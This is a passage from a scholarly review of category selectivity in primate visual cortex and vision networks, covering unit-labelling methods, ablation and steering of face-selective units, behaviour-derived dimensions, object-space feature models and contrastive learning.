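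A unit's moderate responses can also have a different cause from its strong ones. One researcher on Goh and colleagues' team noticed that the kinds of images some CLIP units responded to changed abruptly between medium and strong activation. A label based on such a unit's top 20 images would describe only its strong responses.

A fixed list of concepts causes another kind of error. As Bau and colleagues acknowledge, a unit can match something people would easily recognise but score badly because Broden has no label for it. This is a serious limitation for the behavioural view, because Broden's concepts are objects, scenes, parts, textures, materials and colours, and none describes whether a dog looks friendly or a person is about to speak. If a unit tracked such a property, Network Dissection would have to label it "dog" or "head", or leave it unlabelled. Free-text captions can in principle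 name these properties, but only if the person or model writing the caption comes up with them.

Labelling errors are hardest to detect when properties occur together. Photographs of faces usually contain skin, two dark spots above a third, a rounded outline, and somebody the viewer might deal with. If a unit's top twenty images all show faces, the unit could be responding to any of these properties. Looking at more top images won't help if the properties nearly always occur together in the collection. "Face" is then only the most obvious of several labels that fit, and the unit may respond to something quite different, as with a "deer" unit that turned out to respond more strongly to grainy images.

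### Checking labels against other images

A good label should predict how a unit responds to images that nobody used to choose the label. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that most human studies skip this test, because raters see only the top images. They propose measuring the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the named concept across a whole image set:

ρ = average of [(a − mean of a) / SD of a] × [(c − mean of c) / SD of c]

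Here a is the unit's activation for an image, c is 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 if it does not, and SD is the standard deviation. A correlation of 1 means that the label predicts the activation perfectly. If the monarch unit is treated as "on" for its top 60 photographs and "off" for all others, its precision is still 98%, but its correlation with "monarch" is only about 0.22, because it is off for most of the monarch photographs.

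The correlation is expensive to measure because someone has to check every image for the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that this costs about $600 per unit and label. They reduced the cost by showing raters mainly the images that would affect the result most, then correcting for the uneven sample. Raters also made mistakes on about 13% of images, and at that rate false sightings of a rare concept can outnumber real ones. The team therefore combined several ratings of each image, taking into account the error rate and the concept's rarity. Together these changes cut the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720.

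Linear Explanations gave the best labels overall in a comparison on two vision networks, ahead of recent methods that use language models. Its labels can list several concepts with different weights. The result suggests that a short name like "dog detector" is often too simple for an ordinary unit, but it does not show which concept, if any, matters to the rest of the network.

Another test generates new images from a unit's label. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) does this for neurons in two visual areas of the monkey brain, V1 and V4, using digital twins, which are models of the recorded neurons. It describes in words the images that activate each neuron strongly and weakly, then generates new images from those descriptions. In V4, images made from descriptions of what activates a neuron drove 96.1% of the modelled neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images.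 Images made from descriptions of what suppresses a neuron pushed 97.6% below the 5th percentile. Random images did this for only about 10%.

These results show that a description in words can capture much of what drives a visual neuron. But the images were tested on the models, not on the monkeys. More importantly for face labels, an image generator prompted for a face will produce skin, eyes and a rounded outline, so the image could activate a unit strongly even if the unit responds to only one of these features.

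Comparison images can help separate such properties. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) examines whether vision-language models label convolutional units and sparse-autoencoder features better when given contrasting examples. For a supposed face unit, useful contrasts would include hands, which have skin but no eyes, and clocks, which are round but not alive. If the unit responded to neither, "skin" and "round" would be less likely explanations. However, the choice of contrasts limits what the comparison can show, just as the choice of categories limits what a localizer can show.

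### Suppressing and driving labelled units

All the evidence so far concerns what activates a unit. To find out whether the network depends on the unit, researchers change its activation and see how the output changes. They can silence chosen units, which is called ablation, to see what the network can no longer do, or increase the units' activation to see what that makes the network do.

Ari Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that highly selective units were not especially important to their networks' performance. Another study from that year, which Gale and colleagues cite, found that removing the units most selective for a category tended to harm recognition of that category more than recognition of others. These findings are compatible because a unit can matter for one category but make little difference to accuracy averaged over hundreds of categories.

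AlKhamissi and colleagues carried out a more targeted test on Topo-Omni. They had trained this network so that units with similar responses lie close together on a simulated sheet of cortex. After locating the face-selective units, they calculated how much each one's average response to faces exceeded its average response to the other categories. The list of these differences, v, is the direction in which faces move the units. They then changed the units' responses, r, while the network processed an image:

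new r = r + λv

A positive λ drives the units towards their usual response to faces, and a negative λ suppresses them. For example, if a unit averages 5 for faces and 4 for everything else, its entry in v is 1. With λ = −1, its average response to faces drops to 4, its normal level for everything else, and its average response to everything else drops to 3. Silencing the unit would instead set every response to zero.

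AlKhamissi and colleagues suppressed the top 10% of the face-selective units in the vision encoder. The network then almost completely failed to identify faces, while its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects stayed largely the same. Suppressing the units selective for bodies, scenes or objects left face identification nearly intact. When they artificially activated 15% of the face-selective units, the network classified nearly every stimulus as a face. Activating body, scene or object units had similar but much weaker effects.

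This is much better evidence for a label than the images that activate a unit most. Changing the face units' activity altered the network's answers, so that activity is not a mere by-product. The damage was also specific to faces, since performance on the other categories did not suffer. These effects are surprising because the units prefer faces only weakly on average. The network's false reports of faces resemble those of the patient who saw parts of faces on a box during brain stimulation.

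However, the category is built into the intervention, because v comes from comparing faces with everything else. Adding v recreates part of the network's usual response to a face. A useful test would be to make equally large random changes to the same units. If these rarely produced reports of faces, the effect would depend on the particular pattern of activity, not just on disturbing those units.

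Even with that control, the test could not show that the units represent faces as such. "Face identification" here means giving the right category for an image, not recognising whose face it is. Suppose the units responded to a pair of eyes, or to signs that something might be worth interacting with socially. In a test with faces, bodies, scenes and objects, the network could rely mainly on such a property to classify an image as a face. Removing the property would then make the network miss faces, and adding it would make the network label other images as faces. The category view, the behavioural view and the feature view therefore all predict what AlKhamissi and colleagues found.

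The task was categorisation, so it could only measure success and failure at identifying categories. A different task might reveal a wider role, as when stimulating monkeys' face regions also changed their judgements of some objects. Topo-Omni's face units might likewise help it judge where someone is looking or whether an animal seems friendly, which a naming test would not show.

### Information that is present and information that is used

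Causal tests also matter because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle distinguish two meanings of "representation" in *Representation with a capital 'R'*. In the weaker sense, a system represents something if an experimenter can read it from the system's activity. In the stronger sense, which they write with a capital R, the system must use that information. For example, experimenters can tell houses from chairs using activity in face-selective cortex, but if the brain does not use that activity to recognise houses and chairs, the region does not Represent them.

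Topo-Omni illustrates the difference between the information units carry and the information the network can use. Subtracting the same amount from a unit's response to every image leaves the differences between its responses unchanged, so an experimenter could fit a new decoder to the shifted responses and still tell faces from objects. The rest of the network cannot adjust to the shift because its weights are fixed, so it no longer identifies faces even though those units still carry the information.

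By this standard, the units do play a role in reporting faces. Prince and colleagues' argument also fits well with the behavioural view, since both connect what a region or unit represents with what the system does with it. But if use determines content, researchers need to know all the important uses, and a single naming task covers only one. A unit that helps with naming faces, following gaze and judging friendliness would need a broader label than "face detector".

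Prince and colleagues show that two models can match brain activity about equally well even when they rely on units that the network uses differently. They built two models that predict the average response of one person's FFA from the same layer of AlexNet. Both are weighted sums of unit activations, but one allows any weights, while the other allows only a small number of weights, all positive. The two models predicted responses to 1,000 new images about equally well. The researchers then silenced the 1% of AlexNet units with the largest weights in each model and measured how much accuracy the network lost for 1,000 object categories.

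The two sets of losses had a correlation of only 0.149. With the model restricted to positive weights, several of the worst-affected categories were ones whose photographs often include faces, such as "trombone" and "balance beam". With the other model, they included "container ship" and "pole". So two groups of units can match the FFA equally well and still do quite different things in the network. Likewise, the sparse features that Mao and colleagues matched to FFA voxels have activity resembling that of a face region, and the images that activate them most show faces, but only an intervention could show whether the network uses them to recognise faces.

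## The view that selectivity reflects what matters for behaviour

People usually look at things for a purpose beyond identifying them, such as walking around them, picking them up, or judging whether they are dangerous. Ritchie and colleagues think these uses of vision explain the layout of the occipitotemporal cortex. On their view, a region that a localizer marks as face-selective is the visual part of a wider brain network for interacting with other people and animals. It responds strongly to faces because faces carry much of the information needed for these interactions, and it should also respond to other things that carry such information.

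They accept that localizer results are robust, and say that much of their own research has relied on them. But they reject the inference that because responses to faces and objects reliably differ, the cortex must be organized around the category "face".

### One scene, two goals

To get past a woman walking her dog, a jogger may need to see how wet the grass is, how far away the trees are, how fast the woman is walking, where she is looking, how firmly she holds the leash and whether the dog looks friendly. These properties have almost nothing in common visually, which Ritchie and colleagues call visual diversity. They also belong to a person, an animal, an artefact and a landscape, which the category view assigns to different regions. The properties that matter also change with the place. For example, the jogger doesn't need to check for wet grass on an indoor track.

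The other problem is that behavioural relevance depends on the viewer's goal as well as on what is in view. If the jogger stops to pet the dog, the dog's friendliness, the woman's gaze and her grip on the leash matter more, while her speed and the state of the grass matter less. No analysis of the image alone could therefore recover behavioural relevance.

Ritchie and colleagues say they mean broad classes of behaviour, such as navigation, social interaction and handling objects, much as biologists who study wild animals group behaviour into foraging or detecting threats. This is their reply to the objection that if every passing goal had its own code, nobody could say anything general about the visual cortex. Using broad classes affects what would count as a test. Switching from running past the dog to petting it crosses from navigation to social interaction. Switching from petting the dog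 to calming it stays within one class, so the view makes no clear prediction about that change.

### Why neither the stimulus nor its category settles the behaviour

Many researchers accept that scene regions represent what matters for navigation, such as distance, openness and where a person could walk. Ritchie and colleagues think this still ties one kind of stimulus too closely to one kind of behaviour. Scene experiments often use pictures without people or animals, but anyone walking down a busy street has to steer around other people. Someone's gaze can show that they want to talk, and also which side they will pass on. Ritchie and colleagues concede that a few links between stimulus and behaviour do seem fixed, because people can only socialise with something that is alive and can act.

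Second, Ritchie and colleagues argue that people hardly ever categorise for its own sake outside laboratories and early schooling. They therefore object to treating categorisation as one of the visual cortex's tasks, alongside navigation and social interaction, as some researchers do. Nobody would call seeing a dog as brown or furry a natural behaviour, and they see no reason to treat seeing it as a dog differently.

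People can see that an unfamiliar object is rigid before they pick it up, and may only discover what it is by handling it. This counts against a claim that defenders of categories could fall back on, that the brain has to categorise a thing before it can work out which of its properties matter.

That example shows that categorisation is sometimes unnecessary, but not that it is rarely necessary. The friendly dog counts against the argument, because a swishing tail means different things in dogs and cats, so a viewer judging the animal's mood should know which it is. The argument is convincing for properties like wetness or rigidity, but weaker for social properties, which are the ones relevant to face and body regions.

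### Spread across the cortex, sparse at each place

Ritchie and colleagues propose replacing categories with dimensions, which are graded properties on which any image can score high or low. Each of their dimensions would summarise many visible properties that vary together in real scenes and matter for some class of behaviour. One example is "animacy", a label they suspect covers a graded mixture of how human a thing looks and how capable of action it seems.

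In this model, each dimension affects responses across much of the cortex, but only some dimensions affect responses at any one place. Ritchie and colleagues describe this code as widely distributed and locally sparse. Where a few dimensions dominate, and those few matter for the same class of behaviour, a localizer will find a "selective" region. That region's weaker responses to other things are then part of the code, and researchers should explain them instead of discarding them as noise. Sparseness can vary. Shape and colour may matter almost everywhere, while written words may have a very local code, because reading is a specialised skill that people learn late and that depends on links to language.

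A weighted sum captures the idea:

r = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

Here r is the response of a voxel, the d's are the image's scores on the n dimensions, and the w's are the voxel's weights. Ritchie and colleagues state their proposal in words, but in this equation it means that the weights can depend on the goal. Suppose a voxel in a scene region has a weight of 3 for spatial layout and 0.5 for the presence of agents. A crowded path that scores 2 on both gets a response of 6 + 1 = 7. An empty path that scores 2.5 on layout and 0 on agents gets 7.5, so the voxel slightly prefers the empty path. If the viewer now has to find a way through the crowd, the weight for agents might rise to 1.5. The crowded path then gets 6 + 3 = 9 and the empty one still gets 7.5, so the preference reverses, which would be a change in tuning rather than in gain.

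Ritchie and colleagues support this view with experiments in which people learned to read fonts made of pictures of faces or scenes. After training, these fonts evoked larger responses than before in parts of the left hemisphere that already responded to ordinary print. So a region associated with reading can respond more strongly to pictures of faces once people use those pictures to read. But the change may reflect what the volunteers learned over the training period. It is not evidence that the weights shift from one moment to the next when a person's goal changes.

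The model also needs to explain why the clusters lie where they do. Researchers usually appeal to a region's connections with the rest of the brain, its stage in the processing hierarchy, and older maps of simple visual features. Ritchie and colleagues keep all three but reinterpret them. They put connections first, because they take a cluster to be the visual end of a network for navigation, social life or tool use. They suggest that the feature maps partly reflect regularities in behaviour. For example, things within reach tend to appear low in the visual field. The monkeys that grew up without seeing faces, and never developed face regions, also missed out on normal face-to-face contact, so that result fits both views.

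### Sixty-six dimensions from odd-one-out judgements

The model builds on a study by Contier, Baker and Hebart (2024), *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*; Chris Baker is an author of both papers. They began with THINGS, a database of 26,107 photographs covering 1,854 object concepts. In an online task, 12,340 volunteers saw three objects side by side and picked the odd one out, which produced 4.7 million judgements. A computer model then searched for a small set of dimensions that would predict the choices. Every object gets a score of zero or more on each dimension, and when two of the three objects have similar scores, people should pick the third as the odd one out.

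Sixty-six dimensions predicted individual choices almost as well as possible, given how inconsistent people's own answers are. Some dimensions are conceptual, such as "animal-related", and others are visual, such as "red" or "round". The judgements had used only one photograph per concept, so the scores could not distinguish a red apple from a green one. To score every photograph, the team trained a model to predict the 66 scores from the activity of CLIP's image encoder.

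Three people each viewed 8,740 photographs of 720 concepts, for half a second per photograph, over 12 brain-scanning sessions. Contier and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of the dimensions to each voxel's responses and tested its predictions on sessions they had left out of the fit. The dimensions predicted responses throughout the visual cortex, including its earliest stages, and did so best in the occipitotemporal cortex.

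The weights also recovered the familiar regions. When the team searched all 26,107 photographs for those whose scores best matched each region's average weights, they found faces for the FFA, body parts for the EBA and scenes for the PPA. The FFA and the EBA had very similar profiles, differing mainly in their weight on a "head-related" dimension. Supporters of the behavioural view can cite the similarity, since both regions would serve social life, but the difference can also be used to support the category view, because "head-related" is close to another name for the category of faces.

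To measure how few dimensions drive a voxel, the team used a standard index of sparseness:

s = (√n − Σ|x| / √Σx²) / (√n − 1)

The x's are the voxel's n weights. With weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1, the fraction in the middle is 4/2 = 2, and s is 0. With weights of 5, 0, 0 and 0, the fraction is 1, and s is 1. Weights of 4, 3, 0 and 0 give 7/5 = 1.4, and s is 0.6. Face and body regions had the sparsest weights in all three people. Scene regions were less consistent, and the effect was largely absent in regions selective for text. The index ignores suppression, because the team set negative weights to zero before computing it. A voxel that many dimensions suppress can therefore look as though it depends on very few.

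Contier and colleagues conclude that category-selectivity is a special case of sparse tuning. They also searched for sparsely tuned patches that no localizer had marked, and found two. One, in front of the FFA, matched photographs of animal faces best. The other, in the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, matched sweet food.

They then compared the dimensions with a category model that recorded which of 52 kinds of thing, including faces and body parts, each photograph contained. To favour the category model, they limited the rival model to 30 dimensions. In face, body and scene regions, the two models shared a median of 19% of the explainable variation. The dimensions uniquely explained a further 10%, and the categories only 2%.

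The dimensions clearly outperformed the categories, but it is harder to say why. Dimension scores are graded and differ between two photographs of the same kind of object, whereas a category label is either on or off. A finer description will usually predict more, whether or not it has anything to do with behaviour. The dimensions also accounted for a median of 8% beyond the categories in early visual cortex, which suggests that some of their advantage comes from colour and texture. In the disputed regions, the two models overlapped more than they differed.

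### Similarity is not yet relevance

Nobody in this study had a goal like the jogger's. The online volunteers compared objects without intending to do anything with them, and the three people in the scanner had the same task throughout. An image's score on "animal-related" is the same whether the viewer wants to avoid the animal or pet it. Contier and colleagues estimated one fixed set of weights per voxel for the weighted sum, which is evidence about how responses depend on the image but not about how those weights change with the viewer's goal.

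The dimensions also leave out most of what the jogger needs to know. They came from choices of the odd one out among three object concepts, so they separate dogs from benches much better than friendly dogs from hostile ones. CLIP supplied scores for individual photographs, but only on the same 66 dimensions, and those choices don't depend on details such as how firmly someone is holding a leash.

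The case for calling the dimensions relevant is that similarity underlies many things people do, such as categorising, generalising and communicating. Contier and colleagues present similarity as a common stand-in for mental representations of objects, and acknowledge that it misses many possible behaviours. They seem to have become a little more cautious since they titled an earlier version of the paper *Distributed representations of behaviorally-relevant object dimensions in the human visual system* (2023). The published title uses "behaviour-derived" instead, which is more accurate, although they still write that the dimensions capture behaviourally relevant information.

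Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that the dimensions in their model would come from relevance to natural behaviour, not from judged similarity. Contier and colleagues' study shows that a code of this general form can describe the cortex. But nobody has yet derived dimensions from behavioural relevance, so that part of the proposal remains untested.

### What the view predicts for brains and networks

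Ritchie and colleagues use the model to predict that regions with a category label will show graded selectivity for a broad range of visible properties. The face region, for example, should respond in varying degrees to bodies, places or tools if these matter for social interaction. They find some support for this in their re-analysis of responses to the 720 THINGS concepts. They also predict that the size of this selectivity, and how much of the cortex shows it, will change when people take up goals from different classes of behaviour.

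Neither prediction is as distinctive as it first seems. The cells would also give graded responses if they responded to general visual features, because objects share features with faces to different degrees. The prediction about goals, as Ritchie and colleagues word it, would be satisfied by a change in gain alone in the face region, which Kanwisher could accept. Their model includes a bolder claim, that agents come to drive a scene region when the viewer has to navigate among them. Testing this would require tasks that resemble natural behaviour, and Ritchie and colleagues say that fMRI experiments so far have mostly used arbitrary ones.

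Several groups have trained artificial networks to recognise objects, faces and scenes, and found that units with similar preferences cluster together somewhat as they do in the brain. Ritchie and colleagues say that this work verifies the usual view without testing it, because the researchers look for selectivity using the same few categories. They make a similar complaint about the data used to score how brain-like a network is, including the public benchmarks Brain-Score and the Algonauts Project. The data often come from category-selective regions, which favours networks that separate categories well.

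They expect that networks trained only to classify objects or scenes will do badly once the comparison includes many kinds of stimulus and many tasks, and that researchers will have to build new models around a richer set of behaviours. The prediction is definite, but such a failure could have two causes. A classifier might lack units for properties such as friendliness or slipperiness because it never needed them to name objects, which better training could fix. A classifier that takes only an image as input will also fail to match any brain response that changes with the task, whatever its training objective. Researchers would need to find out which cause was responsible before counting the failure as support for the behavioural view.

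### Earlier versions of the idea

Peelen and Downing connected these regions with behaviour before Ritchie and colleagues did. In 2017 they tied each region's format to real tasks, and their examples show why the formats should differ. A person's identity doesn't change with posture, but posture is essential for understanding what they are doing. A useful representation of a hammer has to distinguish the handle from the head, a distinction that doesn't apply to numerals.

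Some of their evidence is hard to explain by visual features. In one experiment they cite, people learned to use unfamiliar objects as tools. Afterwards, just looking at the objects activated a tool-selective region and areas outside the visual cortex that support tool use. In other experiments, simple geometric shapes with no eyes, skin or limbs activated the right fusiform gyrus when their movement made them look like social agents. However, a viewer who treats an object as a tool has arguably also categorised it as one, so these results are stronger evidence against the feature view than they are evidence that selectivity reflects behaviour rather than category.

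Bracci and Op de Beeck (2022) took this view further in *Understanding Human Object Vision*. They describe a commute to work in which a crossroads serves as a landmark and an office key is something to grasp and turn. The brain must recognise both, but it needs different information about each. They doubt that any single process of object recognition could explain the whole layout.

They also argue from numbers. People know about 5,000 faces, while one estimate puts the number of everyday object categories (cat, chair, cup) at 1,500 to 3,000, most with only a few types to tell apart. If the cortex existed for recognition alone, it might make sense for faces to occupy about as much of it as thousands of other categories together. But hands and bodies also have selective regions, and people don't seem to recognise thousands of individual hands or bodies.

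Bracci and Op de Beeck's most striking example is that hands and tools have overlapping representations. The two look different and only one is part of a living thing, so neither shape nor category would suggest the overlap. A behavioural account explains it, because people use both to act on the world. In amputees who regularly use an artificial limb, seeing one also activates the visual areas for hands, although its representation remains distinguishable within those areas.

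Peelen and Downing keep a preferred category for each region, whereas Ritchie and colleagues would drop the category and define the region by the behaviour it supports. They also reject treating categorisation as a task on a level with navigation or as a first step in planning an action, and they cite Bracci and Op de Beeck among those who do so. In a case like the crowded path, a scene region's response to people would be incidental if the region is for places, but part of its function if the region is for navigation, since the people are in the way.

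### Which behaviours count?

Mello and Duchaine's commentary on the proposal bears on whether selectivity stays categorical across many kinds of image. Wen and Bi (2025), in *Visual cortex through the lens of language*, fully endorse the move towards behaviour and ask which behaviours should count. Human behaviour ranges from eating and sleeping to celebrating festivals, and the brain presumably does not weight it all equally. They suggest that it favours behaviours essential for survival and adaptation, and single out tool use, which relies on brain networks that are partly specific to humans. Earlier work from Bi's group linked the layout of visual features in visual cortex to fight-or-flight, navigation and handling objects.

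Wen and Bi's main candidate is language. In the infant experiments they describe, nine-month-olds see several members of a category, such as animals. Some hear a new noun with each one ("look at the toma"), some hear a phrase with no new word, and others hear tones. Only the infants who hear the noun then distinguish a new animal from an object such as a fruit. Wen and Bi add that networks trained on images and text, such as CLIP, match the human visual cortex better than networks trained on images alone. They also report that damage to the connections between this cortex and a language area in the left temporal lobe alters how the cortex represents objects.

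The comparison between networks is the weakest evidence here, because CLIP also learned from an unusually large and varied set of images. The evidence from patients is more direct, since it concerns connections in the brain.

Wen and Bi present this as an extension of the framework, but it also creates a problem for it. The noun helped the infants form a category. If language is a high-priority behaviour, then people constantly need to sort things into named kinds, whether they are asking for the salt or warning someone about a dog. Categorisation would then be relevant to behaviour in its own right, and it would not be rare outside the laboratory, contrary to what Ritchie and colleagues claim. One could reject only that claim, accept the rest of their framework, and still conclude that selectivity in the cortex has a good deal to do with categories.

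### Is "relevance" tight enough to be refuted?

In a 2026 reply to the commentaries, Ritchie and his co-authors grant that some raised important issues about how much, if at all, the framework differs from category-selectivity, and that much theoretical and empirical work remains. Much of the difficulty comes from the vagueness of "relevance".

Ritchie and colleagues say that researchers should look to the behaviour to decide which properties are relevant. But nearly every visible property matters for something that people do, so it is easy to find a behaviour that fits a result after the fact. For instance, they explain an overlap between food-selective and tool-selective cortex by noting that people handle both food and tools with their hands. The overlap gives this kind of explanation little support, because they could also have explained an overlap between the food region and a face region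 by noting that people eat together.

The model can also accommodate negative results. For example, the FFA's response to faces might stay exactly the same when a volunteer switches from a social task to a navigation task. Ritchie and colleagues allow that faces and bodies may be inherently important for some behaviour whatever the current goal, so a constant response would not necessarily count against the model. Similarly, a scene region's response might not depend on gaze direction, even when gaze matters for getting through a crowd. They suggest that an occasional need of this kind may strengthen a weak response within the scene region, or that the region may instead get the information from a social region through "cross-talk". They reasonably regard the choice between these as an empirical question, but until someone settles it for a given region, the model is compatible with both a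 change and no change in that region.

Contier and colleagues face the same difficulty with a still bolder idea, that even early visual cortex prefers simple features because this helps behaviour. They say that their data can't test this idea, and that comparing their dimensions with a model of simple features would neither support nor refute it.

Researchers could still make the view refutable by measuring relevance separately from the brain response. They could hide one property at a time, such as the dog's posture or the woman's gaze, and record how much worse people become at passing the dog or approaching it. The drop in performance would give each property a relevance score for each goal. Researchers could then scan other people with both goals and predict, before looking at the data, which weights should rise in which regions. If the scores predicted responses no better than category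 labels and simple visual features did, or if the weights did not change across several pairs of very different behaviours, that would be strong evidence against the view.

Ritchie and colleagues recommend some of what is needed, including models whose predictors describe behavioural relevance and experiments in which volunteers alternate between dozens of tasks. They don't supply the independent score, or a rule for when a region should change its own response and when it should draw on another region's. Without those, the idea that selectivity follows behaviour is more useful for suggesting experiments than for ruling out possible results.

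## The view that selectivity comes from general visual features

Clocks, fruits and single eyes can all activate a monkey's face cells, though less strongly than faces do. The cells may therefore respond to visual features that often accompany faces but can also occur without them. To test this, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, used the XDream algorithm to evolve images that strongly activated face cells. The images did not have to show realistic objects, and volunteers then assessed them. The team concluded that the cells encode visual features rather than the meaning "face". Supporters of this third view hold that neurons respond to features that any object can have to some degree, such as roundness, and that faces have extreme values on the features that some neurons respond to most strongly. This explains selectivity without referring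 to category labels or goals.

### A space for all objects

To test this idea, researchers need a list of features and each object's score on them. Bao, She and colleagues (2020), in *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex*, took theirs from AlexNet, a network trained to classify photographs of objects. They gave the network images of 51 objects, each from 24 angles, and recorded the activity of a late layer. They used principal component analysis to find the combinations of units along which the images differed most. Fifty combinations accounted for 85% of the variation in the layer's activity, so they could treat each image as a point in a 50-dimensional "object space".

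The first dimension runs roughly from spiky things to stubby ones, and the second from inanimate to animate. These labels are interpretations. When the team rebuilt the space from a different set of 1,593 images, the second dimension ran from straight-edged to curved shapes instead.

A cell's response is a weighted sum of the image's scores, as in the model with behaviour-derived dimensions, but here the dimensions come from a network's activity instead of people's similarity judgements. The weights define the cell's preferred axis, the direction in object space in which its response rises fastest.

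For example, suppose a cell has a weight of 1 for both stubbiness and animacy. A face that scores 3 on both raises the cell's response 6 above its average. A clock (3 for stubbiness, −1 for animacy) and a headless body with outstretched limbs (−1 and 3) each raise it by 2, and a ladder (−3 and −3) lowers it by 6. A localizer would class the cell as face-selective, although neither feature is specific to faces.

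Large parts of the monkey's inferior temporal cortex had no known preference. Bao and colleagues electrically stimulated one such area during fMRI and found that it belonged to a network of three connected patches. Recordings from single cells showed that these patches prefer spiky, inanimate things. Another network prefers stubby, inanimate things, the body patches prefer spiky, animate things, and the face patches prefer stubby, animate things. Together they map a space with two dimensions, spiky to stubby and animate to inanimate. This map occurs three times along the cortex, and the cells tolerate more changes in viewpoint at each stage.

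When the team grouped cells by their preferred axes alone, the best number of groups was four, and the groups largely matched the anatomical networks. This match did not extend beyond the first two dimensions.

Two further experiments tested whether position in object space or category better explained the responses. The first used "fake objects" that lay far out in each quadrant. Those in the face quadrant did not look like faces, but the fMRI map was similar to the one for real objects. The second compared bodies that lay just inside the body quadrant with other objects equally far into it. A region for bodies should respond more to the bodies, whereas a region for that part of object space should respond about equally to both. Position in object space described the body patch's responses better than category did.

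In a test on 29 cells, the model left over two-fifths of the explainable variation in responses unaccounted for. It explained 49% of the total variation, while 88% was consistent across repeats. The evidence also comes from monkeys, and it is unclear how far the map extends to humans, according to *The spatial and temporal structure of visual object space*, a project description on researchportal.be.

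### Predicting face selectivity from other objects

In the example above, the responses to the clock, the body and the ladder are enough to work out both weights, which then predict the response to a face. Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea on real cells in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*. They recorded in and around the face patches of macaques, using 447 faces and 932 other objects. A cell's responses to non-face objects predicted how face-selective it was. Those responses should have revealed little about the strength of its preference if the cell preferred faces because of features that only faces have. They also provided information about the cell's tuning that its responses to faces did not.

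Features from networks trained on objects in general could explain this relationship, but colour, simple shape and features from networks trained to classify faces could not. The category view could account for the graded responses if a face template also responded to objects in proportion to their resemblance to a face. It's harder to see why features learned from faces alone would then explain the relationship less well.

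Objects that look like faces, such as an electrical socket with two "eyes" and a "mouth", help separate the effects of features from the effects of their arrangement. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024) compared responses to 100 images of such objects and 100 matched objects without the illusion, at 371 recording sites in monkeys. The responses depended more on the parts of the object than on their face-like arrangement.

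*The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* (2025) recorded brain activity from electrodes implanted in 44 people. Of the 753 sites that responded selectively to human faces, only 21.5% also responded selectively to face-like objects. So most of these sites probably do not just detect two dark spots above a third. They may still respond more strongly to other visual features, such as skin, hair or rounded cheeks, which a face-like object such as a socket lacks.

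Context also affects how face cells respond. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* (2020) reports that face cells in two monkeys responded to the part of a picture where a body implied a face should be, even if something else was there. To explain this, the feature view must count learned relations between a face and its surroundings as features.

### Face units in a network trained without labels

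In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) investigated whether category-selective units would develop in a network trained without category labels. They used contrastive self-supervised learning to train AlexNet on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs.

As with Janini and Cichy's networks, this training rewards similar outputs for two altered copies of a photograph and different outputs for different photographs. Each output is a long list of numbers. Training pushes the output for a photograph of a spaniel towards the output for a cropped copy of it, and away from the outputs for the other photographs in the batch, even those of other spaniels. But two spaniels look more alike than a spaniel and a lorry do, so their outputs still tend to end up near each other. Images of the same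 category therefore group together without category labels.

The version Prince and colleagues used, Barlow Twins, minimises this quantity:

L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

Cᵢⱼ is the correlation, across the batch, between the ith number in the lists for one set of copies and the jth number in the lists for the other set. The first term is smallest when each number varies in the same way for both sets of copies. Giving every photograph the same list would not make this term small, because a number that never varies cannot correlate with anything. The second term, weighted by λ, discourages different numbers from carrying the same information. Some researchers don't call this method contrastive, since it never directly compares one photograph with another, but it has much the same effect as contrastive methods.

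To find selective units, the team used the localizer images from a large human fMRI study: 288 each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters, plus 144 scrambled images. A unit counted as face-selective only if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other kinds. In one late layer, 35.7% of the units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words. These units showed the same selectivity on a second set of 400 colour images. Few units were selective for bodies, possibly because ImageNet has too little variety of posture and social interaction.

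Prince and colleagues then tested what the units contributed to recognition. They trained a simple readout to sort the network's final activity into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, pushing most of its connections towards zero so that each category depended on few units. The readout's five highest-scoring categories included the correct one 61.5% of the time. They then silenced all the units selective for one kind of image and measured how much recognition of each category declined.

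Silencing the face units most reduced recognition of several dog breeds and of categories whose photographs often contain people, such as "seat belt" and "cradle". Silencing the body units mainly affected recognition of animals and clothing, while silencing the scene units affected places and large objects. Silencing the word units impaired recognition of insects, padlocks and wallets. For the ten categories that depended most on the face units, silencing those units lowered accuracy by 53.2 percentage points, while silencing the scene units instead raised it by 2.4 points. The more strongly a category activated a group of units, the more its recognition accuracy fell when that group was silenced (an average correlation of −0.57). Silencing random groups of the same size did not produce this pattern.

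So separate functional roles can develop without separate training for each kind of image, which weakens one argument for specialised mechanisms. However, ImageNet has no "face" category, so this experiment could not show whether the units were necessary for recognising faces. The impaired recognition of dog breeds fits the view that the units detect a general feature, but it could also mean that they detect faces, since dogs have faces too.

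### How well the units predict human brain regions

The team then predicted the responses of 11 category-selective regions in eight people. They used only face units to predict face regions, only scene units to predict scene regions, and so on, and they allowed few weights and no negative ones. They fitted the weights on 1,000 photographs and tested the predictions on 515 others. The correlation between predicted and measured responses averaged 0.69 for the PPA, 0.58 for the first part of the FFA, 0.48 for the EBA and 0.28 for a word region. A correlation of 0.58 means that the predictions account for about a third of the variation in the measured responses, some of which is noise.

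When Prince and colleagues allowed negative weights, every group of selective units predicted every region reasonably well. For instance, scene units could predict a face region because the two tend to have opposite responses. A good prediction is therefore weak evidence that a unit and a region share a preference, unless the method limits how units can be combined.

A network trained only to recognise individual people predicted the same part of the FFA less well, with a correlation of 0.32. This suggests that the FFA's responses to varied photographs depend on features that distinguish faces from other things, as well as features that distinguish one face from another. But Prince and colleagues did not test many individual faces, and they acknowledge that models may need training on faces to explain how these regions tell people apart.

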